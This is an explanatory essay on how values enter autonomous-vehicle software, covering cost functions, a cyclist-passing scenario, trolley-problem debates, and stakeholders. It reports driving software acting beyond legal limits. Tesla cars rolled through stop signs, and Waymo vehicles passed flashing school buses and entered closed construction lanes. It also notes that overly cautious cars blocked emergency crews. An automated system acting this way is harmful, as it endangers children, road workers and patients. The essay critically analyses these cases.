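# Value-sensitive design and ethical programming of autonomous vehicles: which values, whose values, and what to do when the public disagrees

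## How driving software comes to carry value judgments

An automated vehicle is one whose software does all the driving, including monitoring the road, for at least part of a journey. Driving involves many small trade-offs. A driver who wants to arrive sooner accepts a little more danger or puts it on someone else, and a driver who gives a pedestrian extra room may hold up the people behind. Human drivers make these trade-offs by habit, mostly without noticing. Engineers make many of them in advance for automated vehicles, for a whole fleet at once, through formulas and training data. In doing so, they build values into the software, where values are the things people consider important in life, such as safety, fairness or privacy.

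*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering society SAE International, sets out the usual six-level scale for driving systems. At level 0, the car at most gives warnings or intervenes briefly, as with automatic emergency braking. At level 1 it helps with steering or speed, and at level 2 with both. The driver remains in charge at all three levels, as Choi explains in *SAE Updates Its Levels of Driving Automation*. At level 3, the software does all the driving, but a person must take over when it signals. At level 4, nobody has to take over as long as the vehicle stays within set limits, such as one part of a city. Level 5 has no such limits. Here, "automated vehicles" means those at level 3 or above. Despite its name, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) does not qualify, because the driver must watch the road throughout.

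Driverless vehicles, in which nobody aboard is expected to take over, now carry passengers mainly as robotaxis in the United States and China. *美中Robotaxi市場邁入爆發成長 2026年產值成長100% 合計估達8.5億美元* (DIGITIMES, 2026) puts the number deployed by October 2026 at nearly 6,000 in 14 US cities and more than 6,700 in six Chinese cities. In California alone, Waymo, the robotaxi company of Google's parent Alphabet, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, according to state data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

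### From sensors to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of modules. Cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser light, collect raw data. A localisation module compares the data with a stored map to work out where the vehicle is. A perception module identifies objects, such as a parked van, a cyclist ahead or an oncoming car, and estimates their positions and speeds. A prediction module forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. The planner then chooses the vehicle's path and speed for the next few seconds, and a control module converts that plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

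Very little of this is certain. The cyclist may swerve round a pothole, and the van may hide a pedestrian. *The folly of trolleys* (Roff, 2018) describes automated driving as a sequence of choices, each based on probabilities and replaced by the next as new sensor readings arrive. The planner in *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023) plans four seconds ahead, in steps of a fifth of a second, and produces a new plan twenty times a second. At that rate, a five-second overtaking manoeuvre involves about a hundred successive plans, and the car can still drop back behind the cyclist during the early ones.

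Newer systems are less clearly divided into stages. In end-to-end learning, engineers train the whole system together, using errors in the final driving action to adjust every part. Tesla uses a single neural network that runs from camera images to steering and acceleration. Waymo keeps distinct parts, which *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes: a fast component that locates objects, a slower vision-language model that interprets odd scenes such as a burning vehicle, and a decoder that predicts other road users' behavior and generates paths. A separate layer then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The two companies present these as rival approaches, but Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people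 think* makes a fair case that they differ less than either company admits, since Waymo also trains its parts end to end.

### Constraints and cost functions

At any moment a car could follow a great many paths, and engineers narrow them down with two devices. A constraint is a condition that a planned path must meet. The car cannot turn more sharply than its steering allows, for example, and its path must not run through another vehicle. A path that breaks a constraint is out, however quick or comfortable it would have been. A cost function is a formula that scores each possible path so that the planner can pick the lowest score. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, use one with four terms:

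path cost = w₁ × length + w₂ × smoothness + w₃ × obstacle clearance + w₄ × traffic rules

The four terms penalize a path for being long, being jerky, running close to obstacles, and entering an area the traffic rules prohibit. The four w's are weights that set how much each penalty counts relative to the others. If an engineer raises w₃, the car will take a longer or less smooth path to stay farther from obstacles.

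An engineer's choice between a constraint and a cost also matters. The planner cannot break a traffic rule written as a constraint, however much time that would save, but it can break one written as a cost if the benefit outweighs the penalty. Suryana and colleagues normally give the traffic-rule cost such a large weight that the planner treats the oncoming lane much like a solid obstacle. If the weight is low enough, the planner can enter that lane.

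Developers often set a planner's weights by trying values until the car drives acceptably. The planner in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction and Application in Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) weighs risk from other traffic against crossing the road boundary, missing the target speed and straying from the route, and the paper briefly mentions that the four weights "were manually set". *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* tunes its planner differently for two kinds of prediction "to motivate overtaking behavior", with the weight on speed three times as high in one case as in the other. Such tuning is ordinary engineering and may be enough for testing an algorithm, but on a public road the weight on speed also helps determine how long a car stays behind a bicycle.

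A learned system may have no line of code where w₃ appears, but it still contains the trade-off. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common training recipe in two phases. First the network copies human drivers, picking up both their competence and their biases. Then engineers improve it with reward signals for goals such as wider safety margins, smoother speed and fewer human interventions. Someone has to choose whose driving the network copies and how much each reward counts. Waymo has an automated critic that looks for faults in safety, legal compliance, smoothness and comfort, which is a list of values of a sort. Understanding AI reports that Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gives the difficulty of "codifying human values" as a reason for dropping hand-written modules. In his talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), Elluswamy points out that a rule against driving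 through puddles will eventually conflict with a rule against entering the oncoming lane, and that the right answer depends on the whole scene, including what the car cannot see.

### A car behind a cyclist

Suppose an automated vehicle comes up behind a slow cyclist on a road with one lane in each direction. It can wait behind the cyclist, pass closely within its own lane, or pass wide by crossing the centre line towards oncoming traffic.

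Waiting behind the cyclist is safe for people in the oncoming lane, but it delays the car's passengers. It can also affect the cyclist, since Suryana and colleagues cite studies in which prolonged close following raised cyclists' stress and sense of danger. Passing close saves the passengers time and leaves oncoming traffic alone, but it puts the cyclist at risk. Passing wide gives the cyclist room but shifts the risk to the car's passengers and anyone coming the other way.

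Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, and that harm can be very unequal. A collision that dents a car door can kill a cyclist. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, where they criticize planners that measure risk only from the automated vehicle's side. They argue that reducing the vehicle's own risk does not necessarily reduce anyone else's and may increase it. This suggests that a planner which counts only harm to its own passengers will favor passing a cyclist closely more than it should.

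The weights in the cost function determine whether the car waits, passes close or passes wide. A heavy penalty on entering the oncoming lane rules out passing wide, a heavy penalty on nearness to other road users rules out passing close, and a heavy penalty on delay rules out waiting. An engineer who sets all the penalties equal has still ranked the three options, and so has one who copies the figures from an earlier project. Each weight favours one person's interest over another's, so choosing it is a value judgment, whether or not anybody called it one.

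Suryana and colleagues simulated almost exactly this scene. With the standard planner, the car never overtook the cyclist. It followed behind, speeding up and slowing down, and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. The researchers then added a program that scores the car's conduct from 0 to 1 from the standpoints of a policymaker who wants cars to keep to their lane, a cyclist who wants safety and comfort, and a driver who wants to arrive. After 11.5 seconds the driver's score had dropped below 0.7, which triggered a new plan. The car crossed briefly into the other lane and reached its goal in 18 seconds. The result depended on a few settings, including how long the driver would wait patiently (ten seconds) and how long the cyclist would tolerate being followed closely (five seconds). The team drew on studies of real drivers and cyclists to choose these settings, but somebody still had to decide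 that a score below 0.7 was low enough to change the plan. The team leaves to later work how a planner should choose when the three scores conflict. They also concede that a threshold does not capture how a human driver judges oncoming traffic or poor visibility.

Public debate has more often started from the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Roff objects that the puzzle involves a single choice with known outcomes, whereas an automated vehicle makes many choices with uncertain ones, and that the puzzle distracts from the objectives engineers set. The philosopher Patrick Lin, whom Roff quotes, defends such cases as a way to isolate assumptions, such as whether the number of people killed matters. Both can be right, but the cyclist scene happens every day, and a small bias in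 handling it, repeated across thousands of vehicles, could plausibly matter more than a rare catastrophe.

Streetsblog USA's *The False 'Trolley Problem' At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) argues that a protected cycle lane would remove the choice between hitting a cyclist and swerving into an oncoming car. That is true, and street design carries value judgments too. But engineers still have to make such judgments, because their planning software must drive on the roads that exist now.

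### Value, preference, norm, law and requirement

Discussions of automated vehicles tend to use the word "values" for several things that the cyclist scene separates. The cyclist's safety, the passenger's freedom to get about, and fairness between the two are all values. People would consider them important on any road, on any day.

Preferences are more temporary than values. A passenger who is late wants the car to overtake, but on a Sunday the same passenger may want only a smooth ride. Preferences also depend on who is in the car. One person interviewed by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015) would program a car quite differently for driving alone than for driving with a seven-year-old daughter. With the daughter aboard, the person would be "very, very selfish".

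A social norm is what road users expect of one another. Many drivers expect a car to edge over the line to give a cyclist room, then return promptly to its lane. A legal rule is one that a public authority sets and enforces. In the simulated scene, the law forbids entering the oncoming lane. (Public authorities have begun to write rules for the software itself. UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* that a UN forum adopted the first global regulation for automated driving systems in June 2026.) Norms and laws can conflict without anyone behaving badly. The Stanford interviewee mentions drivers who exceed the speed limit while merging onto a highway because matching the speed of traffic is safer.

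An engineering requirement is a statement precise enough to test, such as "when passing a cyclist, keep at least 1.5 metres to the side, or else stay behind". It may serve a value, a preference, a norm or a law, and readers cannot tell which from the wording alone. Many human drivers roll through stop signs, and Tesla once turned this custom into a requirement. Its software let cars do so at less than 5.6 miles an hour if they detected no pedestrians, cyclists or other cars. US regulators objected that the function was unsafe and, in some states, illegal, and Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and switched the function off (Econlife, 2022).

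Confusing preferences, laws and values leads to bad inferences. A survey showing that passengers get impatient behind bicycles measures a preference, which doesn't settle what is fair to cyclists. The law doesn't settle it either, because waiting and passing close both comply with the lane rule in the simulated scene.

### Three answers to how values get in

Tolksdorf and colleagues observe that balancing safety, travel efficiency and ethics currently falls mainly to the vehicle's designer. Much of the literature tries to make that work more deliberate. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), for example, proposes that designers write out scenes of conflict while analysing requirements, and ask then which value should come first. Three broader approaches differ over where the judgment should be made, and a manufacturer can combine them. Value sensitive design accounts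 for human values throughout the design process by repeated conceptual, empirical and technical investigation. Ethical programming writes or trains a moral standard into the software that chooses the vehicle's actions, such as a limit on the risk it may place on a cyclist. Human-in-the-loop operation keeps a person, on board or at a distance, to supervise or advise the software, so that a human can still make some of the judgments on the road.

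## Which values are at stake on the road

The cyclist scene mostly concerned safety and delay, but automated vehicles affect other values too. Umbrello and Yampolskiy, in *Designing AI for Explainability and Verifiability*, observe that road users already expect one another to act safely and obey traffic rules, and that automation adds concerns such as security and privacy. Roff cites a much longer list that includes beauty and democratic value. No list is final, but each of the ten values below bears on a choice that an engineer or fleet operator has to make.

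| Value | Meaning here | A design choice that turns on it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Low risk of injury for everyone on or near the road | How much room to leave beside a cyclist |
| Mobility | Being able to complete a journey in reasonable time | How long to wait behind an obstruction |
| Legality | Compliance with traffic law, including lawful police directions | Whether a lane rule is a constraint or a cost |
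| Fair treatment | Nobody bears extra danger or delay without a good reason | Whether harm to people outside the car counts as much as harm to passengers |
| Personal autonomy | Making one's own choices about a journey | Whether a passenger can change the route or get out early |
| Privacy | Control over who learns what about oneself | How long to keep camera footage |
| Transparency | Being able to find out and understand what a vehicle did and why | What the car records, and who may see it |
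| Accountability | An identifiable person or company answers for the vehicle's conduct | Whether records show who approved a software release |
| Access | People who cannot drive can use the service | Whether a wheelchair user can board unaided |
| Jobs and public space | Effects on paid work and on who can use the street | Whether staff stay aboard, and where empty cars wait |

Safety can refer to a fleet's average record or to how its cars behave in one kind of scene. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) repeats Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but also reports that they had been driving into closed freeway lanes. Both can be true, and a good average is little use to people working in a closed lane.

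Legality includes obeying police officers as well as posted rules. Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that police sometimes need drivers to ignore those rules and follow an officer's instructions. A car that moves off on a green light while an officer is signalling it to stop breaks the law. One of Waymo's two recalls in November 2026 concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

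A company can be transparent about what went wrong without anyone being held accountable for it, though the two values often go together. In a July 2026 letter to developers, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), noted that human drivers who get in the way of emergency crews face fines and even jail. A driverless car has no driver to punish, so accountability depends on whether the law and the company's records make it possible to hold someone else responsible.

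Personal autonomy differs from mobility because a car can deliver its passengers quickly while giving them no say in how it drives. AIhub describes a design that could let the passenger make some trade-offs, such as between arriving on time and saving energy. Letting the passenger choose how closely to pass a cyclist makes less sense, because the cyclist has not agreed to the risk.

NHTSA's letter lists helping disabled people get around among the benefits of automated vehicles. Access depends on price as well as physical design. Roff doubts that automated deliveries would help poor households far from a supermarket much, because those households may be unable to afford them. Roff also mentions proposals to keep pedestrians off the roadway with overpasses or even electric fences. These might make automated driving safer and faster, but would take part of the street away from people on foot.

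### Legality against mobility: crossing a double line

Suppose a delivery van has stopped in front of an autonomous car, on a road with a double solid line that drivers must not cross. If the lane rule is a constraint, the car waits until the van leaves. The car's passengers are stuck, a queue forms, and an impatient human driver will probably try to overtake the whole queue. If the rule is a cost, the car eventually crosses the line to pass the van.

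The line is mainly there to prevent head-on collisions. On a straight, empty road, a car can cross it without endangering anyone, but not on a blind bend. That suggests a test based on visibility rather than on the passenger's hurry. If passing the van takes eight seconds, an oncoming car at 60 kilometres an hour covers about 133 metres in that time. The planner therefore needs at least that much clear road beyond the point where the car will return to its lane, plus a margin. An engineer who settles for 100 metres gives the passengers more mobility by making people coming the other way less safe.

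There is still a case for strict obedience. A driver who crosses the line once makes a single judgment and answers for it, whereas a company that programs its cars to weigh crossing against other goals has decided in advance to break the law many times. Outsiders can also check a fixed rule more easily than a weighting. Some laws reduce the difficulty by including exceptions. Britain's Highway Code, for example, lets drivers cross a solid centre line to pass a stationary vehicle if it is necessary and the road is clear. Engineers must still define "necessary" and "clear" in terms the planner can test.

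They also have to consider why the lane is blocked. In November 2026 a Waymo car met a rolling roadblock, in which police drive slowly across the lanes to hold traffic back. Rivers reports that the car tried to overtake and went briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked that too. A rule for passing obstructions has to distinguish a deliberate one like this from a delivery van that happens to block the lane.

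### Caution against traffic flow: the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes sent a request for confirmation first. These requests go to remote assistance, where a person outside the vehicle advises the software but does not steer. The cars sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion.

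A car that pauses at a junction where the traffic lights are out slightly delays the people behind it and probably prevents an occasional crash. When hundreds of cars pause on the same afternoon, their requests for help can arrive faster than staff can answer them. Each new request then waits longer than the last, and every waiting car blocks others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, and that operators may struggle to clear such a jam if they treat each car as independent.

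Caution can also reduce safety. AIhub argues that a vehicle that stops whenever it is uncertain could become a hazard. NHTSA's letter of July 2026 describes driverless cars blocking ambulances and firefighters, among other failures around emergency crews. A car that stops because its software is unsure may block an ambulance and delay the patient's care.

Waymo suspended service during the blackout and had its cars pull over. It then began giving the whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that the cars could cross dark junctions "more decisively". Presumably the cars will request help less often, which would block fewer streets but slightly raise the chance of error at each junction. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the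 cars' software. That seems right but incomplete, because the number of staff on duty and the level of uncertainty at which a car calls them are parts of the same design decision.

### School buses and closed lanes

Texas, like other US states, requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. From September 2025, Waymo cars sometimes stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove past it with the lights still flashing. Waymo explains why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August it released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. Using those predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle,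 and drove on to clear the path.

The bus's mobility conflicted with children's safety and the law. The software ranked these values wrongly, though apparently nobody at Waymo had chosen that ranking for this situation. The rule about giving way to buses predated the fault and had caused no such trouble until the predictions changed. Values can therefore conflict in a system even when its engineers have not changed how it ranks them.

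Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles to prioritize staying stopped for a flashing school bus over getting out of another vehicle's way. It knew of 12 citations for illegally passing school buses and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company said it believed its cars now did better than human drivers in these situations. The Austin school district reported five more incidents in November and wanted Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo was comparing its cars with human drivers, many of whom pass school buses illegally, while the district expected the cars to obey the law. The district was also willing to give up some mobility to protect the children.

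Software that ranks values correctly can still endanger people if it acts on wrong information. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did. The car's software may have ranked children's safety correctly, but it was relying on the worker's wrong answer.

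In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the remedy was adequate, since most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta.

Waymo's trouble with freeway construction zones involved a conflict between safety goals. On 18 May 2026, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars either failed to recognise the zone, or put avoiding other freeway hazards ahead of staying out of it, or did both. The filing does not name the other hazards. If they were things like fast traffic or debris, avoiding them would mainly have protected the passengers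 and nearby drivers, while entering the closed lane endangered road workers. The priority given to those hazards would then also raise a question of fair treatment.

The June update made the cars better at recognising construction zones, gave the zones higher priority over other hazards and slowed the cars when they detected they might be in one. Freeway service resumed on 25 June. Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo changed the software again on 6 November, but three cars entered a coned-off closure on 9 November. Nobody was hurt in these later incidents. California then banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo withdrew from freeways nationwide, settling the conflict for now by giving up some mobility.

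### Transparency against privacy: recorded driving data

Investigators could reconstruct the January incident because cameras on the school bus had filmed the traffic and records showed what question the car had sent, what answer it received and where the person who answered worked. Without the record of that exchange, the car's conduct would have looked like another software fault. But footage of a car passing a school bus can also show which children get on at that stop, and a robotaxi's trip log can reveal where a passenger lives, worships or sees a doctor.

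Umbrello and Yampolskiy argue that designers should treat transparency as a means to other values rather than an end. Transparency can help engineers improve a system, the public judge it and investigators trace an error to its cause. Each purpose needs different information. They also warn that people may not understand the data they can access, and that forcing companies to publish all their source code could invite tampering and discourage investment.

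Disclosure conflicts less with privacy when its purpose is specified. Voters and regulators judging whether a fleet is safe need counts of crashes and miles, which reveal almost nothing about any passenger. Even these counts can be hard to get. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) complained of "dangerous gaps" in the data that NHTSA collects, after a Reuters investigation into Tesla's safety claims for its supervised system. Operators could also disclose how they train and supervise remote assistants without identifying riders. In an earlier letter, Senator Markey's office said that standards for this work vary widely between companies.

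Detailed footage is difficult to handle because nobody knows in advance which minute will matter. A reasonable design might keep full recordings for a short time, save the minutes around a crash or traffic violation for longer, and give investigators access on terms that passengers can read beforehand. But someone who complains three months later that a vehicle passed too close may find that the operator has deleted the evidence. Keeping everything for a year would help that person, but it would also increase the risk that footage of every other passenger and passer-by is leaked or misused.

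Cameras inside the car pose a similar problem. Roff notes that sharing rides with strangers would raise questions about surveillance and how to intervene against harassment. A passenger may dislike a cabin camera when alone in a robotaxi but want one when a stranger gets in.

### The dispute over trolley dilemmas

None of these incidents looks much like a trolley problem. Philosophers disagree about whether engineers can still learn anything from trolley cases. Anyone who applies a verdict about a trolley case to a car assumes that the two choices are alike in the ways that matter morally. Critics dispute this because trolley cases involve certain outcomes, a forced choice and a lone decider.

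The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids share Roff's objection that trolley cases assume certainty, while a car can act only on probabilities. Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023) note in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* that even the researchers behind the Moral Machine, a large online survey built on such dilemmas, called their assumption of certainty "technologically unrealistic". The philosopher Geoff Keeling, who defends trolley cases, accepts that real cars face uncertainty but denies that this makes the cases irrelevant. An idealised case holds the probabilities fixed so that people can see which other considerations matter and then apply them to cases involving risk.

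That reply is a sound defence of the method, but it is hard to apply judgments about certain outcomes to risky ones. Roff cites the Allais paradox, which shows why. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so anyone who maximises expected utility and prefers the certain $1 million should also prefer the 11% chance of $1 million. People seem to give certainty extra weight. A judgment about certain deaths may therefore change when the deaths are only possible, and researchers would have to check it against risky cases before relying on it.

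Critics also deny that a car will face a forced choice between two victims, since it will usually have had chances to slow down first. Johannes Himmelreich, another critic, doubts that a car with too little control to avoid a crash would often have enough to choose whom to hit. He would rather study ordinary situations such as crossings and turns. Patrick Lin, whose defence Roff quotes, admits that unavoidable crashes may be rare, but argues that programmers, unlike a panicking driver, have time to think about them beforehand and so bear more responsibility for bad outcomes.

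Rare cases can matter, but that does not mean engineers should train cars on them. Roff argues that a learning system would need hundreds or thousands of practice runs through trolley-like scenes, and that someone would first have to specify the right answer. Tolmeijer and colleagues report a further worry that attention to crashes may draw effort away from correct behavior in everyday traffic. The critics have the stronger case on priorities, but this gives no reason to think that trolley cases raise the wrong moral questions.

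The comparison with trolley cases is weakest where it assumes that one person decides. Nyholm and Smids stress that many people decide in advance how a car will behave, and that they cannot ignore legal responsibility, which trolley cases leave out. Roff quotes a similar complaint from the legal scholar Barbara Fried, who adds that trolley cases do not cover what happens when someone applies the same principle on a large scale. Several bodies handled Waymo's school-bus fix, for example. One company committee approved the update, a safety board later decided on the recall, and a federal agency is now examining the result. Such committees need moral reasons, as a defender of the comparison can reply, but they also need a fair procedure for deciding when their members disagree, and trolley cases do not provide one.

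Roff also suggests, less convincingly, that no dilemma remains under either of two moral views. If killing is always forbidden, the numbers cannot matter, and if only consequences count, the car should save the larger number. But few people hold either view so strictly. Any moving car also creates some risk of killing, and an engineer cannot work out from a flat ban on killing how much risk is acceptable.

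A worked example shows what is left of the dilemma once risk replaces certainty. Suppose engineers are choosing where in its lane a car should drive on a narrow road, with cyclists on the right and oncoming traffic on the left. If the car keeps right, each trip along the road carries a 4-in-a-million chance of hitting a cyclist and a 1-in-a-million chance of hitting an oncoming car. If it keeps left, the chances are 1 in a million and 6 in a million. Suppose also that hitting a cyclist does five times as much harm on average as hitting a car. Over ten million trips, the expected results are:

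| Lane position | Cyclists hit | Oncoming cars hit | Total collisions | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep right | 40 | 10 | 50 | 40 × 5 + 10 = 210 |
| Keep left | 10 | 60 | 70 | 10 × 5 + 60 = 110 |

On any one trip, the car will almost certainly hit nobody, and no engineer has to pick a victim. Across the fleet, though, engineers know roughly how many cyclists and car occupants their choice of lane position will hurt. Keeping right causes fewer collisions but more harm than keeping left, so engineers who think numbers matter must still decide whether to count collisions or harm. Keeping left also moves danger from cyclists to people in oncoming cars, who may fairly ask why they should bear it. The distinction between killing and letting die helps much less here than in the trolley case. A bystander at a switch can leave the trolley alone, but a fleet operator creates danger in either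 lane position and can avoid doing so only by keeping its cars off the road.

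## Whose values count

An engineer who programs a car to drive slightly further left in its lane protects cyclists but increases the risk to people in oncoming cars, probably without having consulted either group. Value sensitive design calls both groups stakeholders. *Designing for Values* uses the broadest definition of a stakeholder, which is anyone a technology affects. That includes nearly everyone who lives near a road, so designers have to work out whom to consult and about what.

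### Direct and indirect stakeholders

In *Value Sensitive Design*, Friedman distinguishes direct stakeholders, who interact with a technology or its output, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without interacting with it. A robotaxi passenger is a direct stakeholder, while a taxi driver who loses fares to robotaxis is an indirect one.

Pedestrians can be direct stakeholders by Friedman's definition, although Umbrello and Yampolskiy, in *Designing AI for Explainability and Verifiability*, class them as indirect, together with the industries that commission the vehicles, and count designers and occupants as direct. When a woman steps towards a crossing, an approaching car detects her, predicts her path and slows down. She sees it slow and decides to cross, so she is responding directly to the car's output, which is its movement.

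Some researchers design automated vehicles' signals for other road users. Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026), in *eHMI for All*, ran a virtual reality experiment in which 40 people encountered an automated vehicle that signalled its intentions to pedestrians, cyclists and drivers. The results differed between the three roles, which suggests that designers cannot assume signals tested only on pedestrians will work for cyclists.

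Umbrello and Yampolskiy allow some movement between the categories, calling the relationship "dynamic and contingent on the scenarios under consideration". Someone asleep in a house beside the road is an indirect stakeholder and becomes a direct one when they use the crossing. This is sensible, but it makes "indirect" a poor general label for pedestrians, because the label is wrong when a car could kill them.

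Whether someone is called a direct or an indirect stakeholder should make little difference in principle. Friedman tells designers to identify both kinds and work out the harms and benefits for each, and the method doesn't give indirect stakeholders less weight. In practice, designers may study customers first, because customers are easy to find and complain to the company. Researchers interviewed 18 robotaxi users and recorded 22 first-person rides in three Chinese cities for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026). They found that low prices, recommendations from acquaintances and curiosity had led people to try the service. The sample did not include people who only share the road with robotaxis. A cyclist, for example, can't use the app's ride ratings to report a taxi that passed too closely.

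The label also gives little indication of how much a person has to lose. A passenger who dislikes robotaxis can usually travel some other way, but a truck driver may lose his career to autonomous vehicles he never encounters.

Children can be direct stakeholders, as passengers or pedestrians, but adults usually have to speak for them, as the Austin school district did in its dispute with Waymo. A survey of existing customers would miss some people who cannot drive. A blind woman, for example, may already encounter automated vehicles as a pedestrian, but her largest interest may be in a taxi service that has not yet reached her city.

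Residents can suffer from decisions unrelated to how the cars drive. *LA neighborhood swamped with parked Waymos causing frustration among residents* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026) reports complaints from people in Westchester that empty Waymo cars were parking on their blocks at all hours and turning quiet streets into staging areas. People who live where companies test their vehicles also have to put up with unfinished software, while many of the benefits go to later customers elsewhere. Few researchers ask them about it, but in *Public Perceptions of Autonomous Vehicles*, Bedekar (2025) surveyed pedestrians and cyclists in Pittsburgh, one of the main US testing cities, about their comfort and worries around these vehicles.

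Nobody can survey future road users. Friedman's advice to build systems that engineers can change after deployment gives these people some protection. A software update can change how closely a car passes a bicycle, but a city that has fenced pedestrians off its roads will find the fencing much harder to undo. Friedman also holds that values such as human welfare and dignity have moral standing whether or not a particular group upholds them. This view gives designers a reason to protect people they cannot survey. But it also lets designers speak for people who might have disagreed with them, so it is a better reason to limit harm than to guess what future people will want.

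### Three grounds for having a say

Everyone whom a car affects has interests that designers should consider, but it does not follow that everyone should help decide how it drives. A person might claim a say because the car exposes them to risk, because they pay for it, or because they belong to the political community that owns the road. In the scene with the slow cyclist, these grounds pick out different people:

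| Person | Exposed to risk | Pays for the ride | Belongs to the community that owns the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local cyclist | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cyclist visiting from abroad | Yes | No | No |
| Passenger from out of town | Yes | Yes | No |
| Local driver coming the other way | Yes, if the car passes wide | No | Yes |
| Local resident who never uses this road | No | No | Yes |

If the right to decide depends on payment, the passenger decides, and a passenger who is late for work will probably want to pass. If it depends on exposure to risk, the cyclists have a stronger claim than the passenger or the oncoming driver, because they have no vehicle body around them. If it depends on membership of the community, the resident who never uses the road gets a vote and the visiting cyclist does not. A town with many drivers and few cyclists might then vote for closer passing.

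Payment is a good reason to let someone who pays make choices that affect only the people in the car, such as the temperature or whether to take the scenic route, but not to let them decide how much room the car leaves a cyclist.

Exposure to risk is a better basis for deciding whose values count, but it cannot give everyone a veto, because then a single objector could keep all cars off the road. More plausibly, it gives people a right to be consulted and some protection against the preferences of customers or voters. For example, a visiting cyclist can reasonably object to a rule that endangers her to save local voters ten seconds, even though she has no vote.

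Membership of the community is a practical basis for deciding whose values count, because communities already have ways to settle disagreements, such as elections and councils. But the same road runs through several communities at once. Murga (2026), in *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, reports that San Diego transportation officials want more local control over automated vehicles, after California barred Waymo from the state's freeways and an incident occurred at a San Diego trolley station. In Minnesota, people disagree even about what the current law allows, because it has no specific rules on automated vehicles. MPR News' *Minneapolis residents weigh in on driverless taxi regulations* (2026) reports that some city council members think this leaves companies free to operate, while state senator Scott Dibble thinks it means they cannot.

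Local control makes sense for parking and blocked streets, because local people bear most of the nuisance. It makes less sense for passing distances, because a car crossing a metropolitan area might have to change how much room it gives cyclists at each city limit, and cyclists would have to know which rule applied.

### The values designers bring

Designers' own values influence the design of an autonomous vehicle, whether or not anyone intends them to. *About VSD*, an introduction to value sensitive design, therefore distinguishes designer values from stakeholder values and from the values that a technology explicitly supports. Keeping them separate is difficult because designers usually decide who the stakeholders are.

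A project at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany shows how this happens. Graubohm, Schräder and Maurer (2020), in *Value Sensitive Design in the Development of Driverless Vehicles*, describe the early design of autoELF, a driverless family vehicle meant to carry children or elderly relatives without another adult aboard. The researchers had previously worked out its functions from the passengers' point of view. They then tried to list everyone with a stake in it, and came up with users, developers, entrepreneurs, maintainers, control-room operators, mobility service providers, other traffic participants, environmental associations, politicians and the authorities that approve vehicles. They split the users into passengers and "indirect users", the family members who plan and supervise the rides, and assigned values to what they considered the most important groups:

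| Group | Values the team assigned |
|---|---|
| Passengers | Safety, security, privacy, trust, freedom, mobility, accessibility, efficiency, ownership, sustainability, aesthetics, haptics (how things feel to the touch) |
| Indirect users | The same as passengers, except for freedom, aesthetics and haptics |
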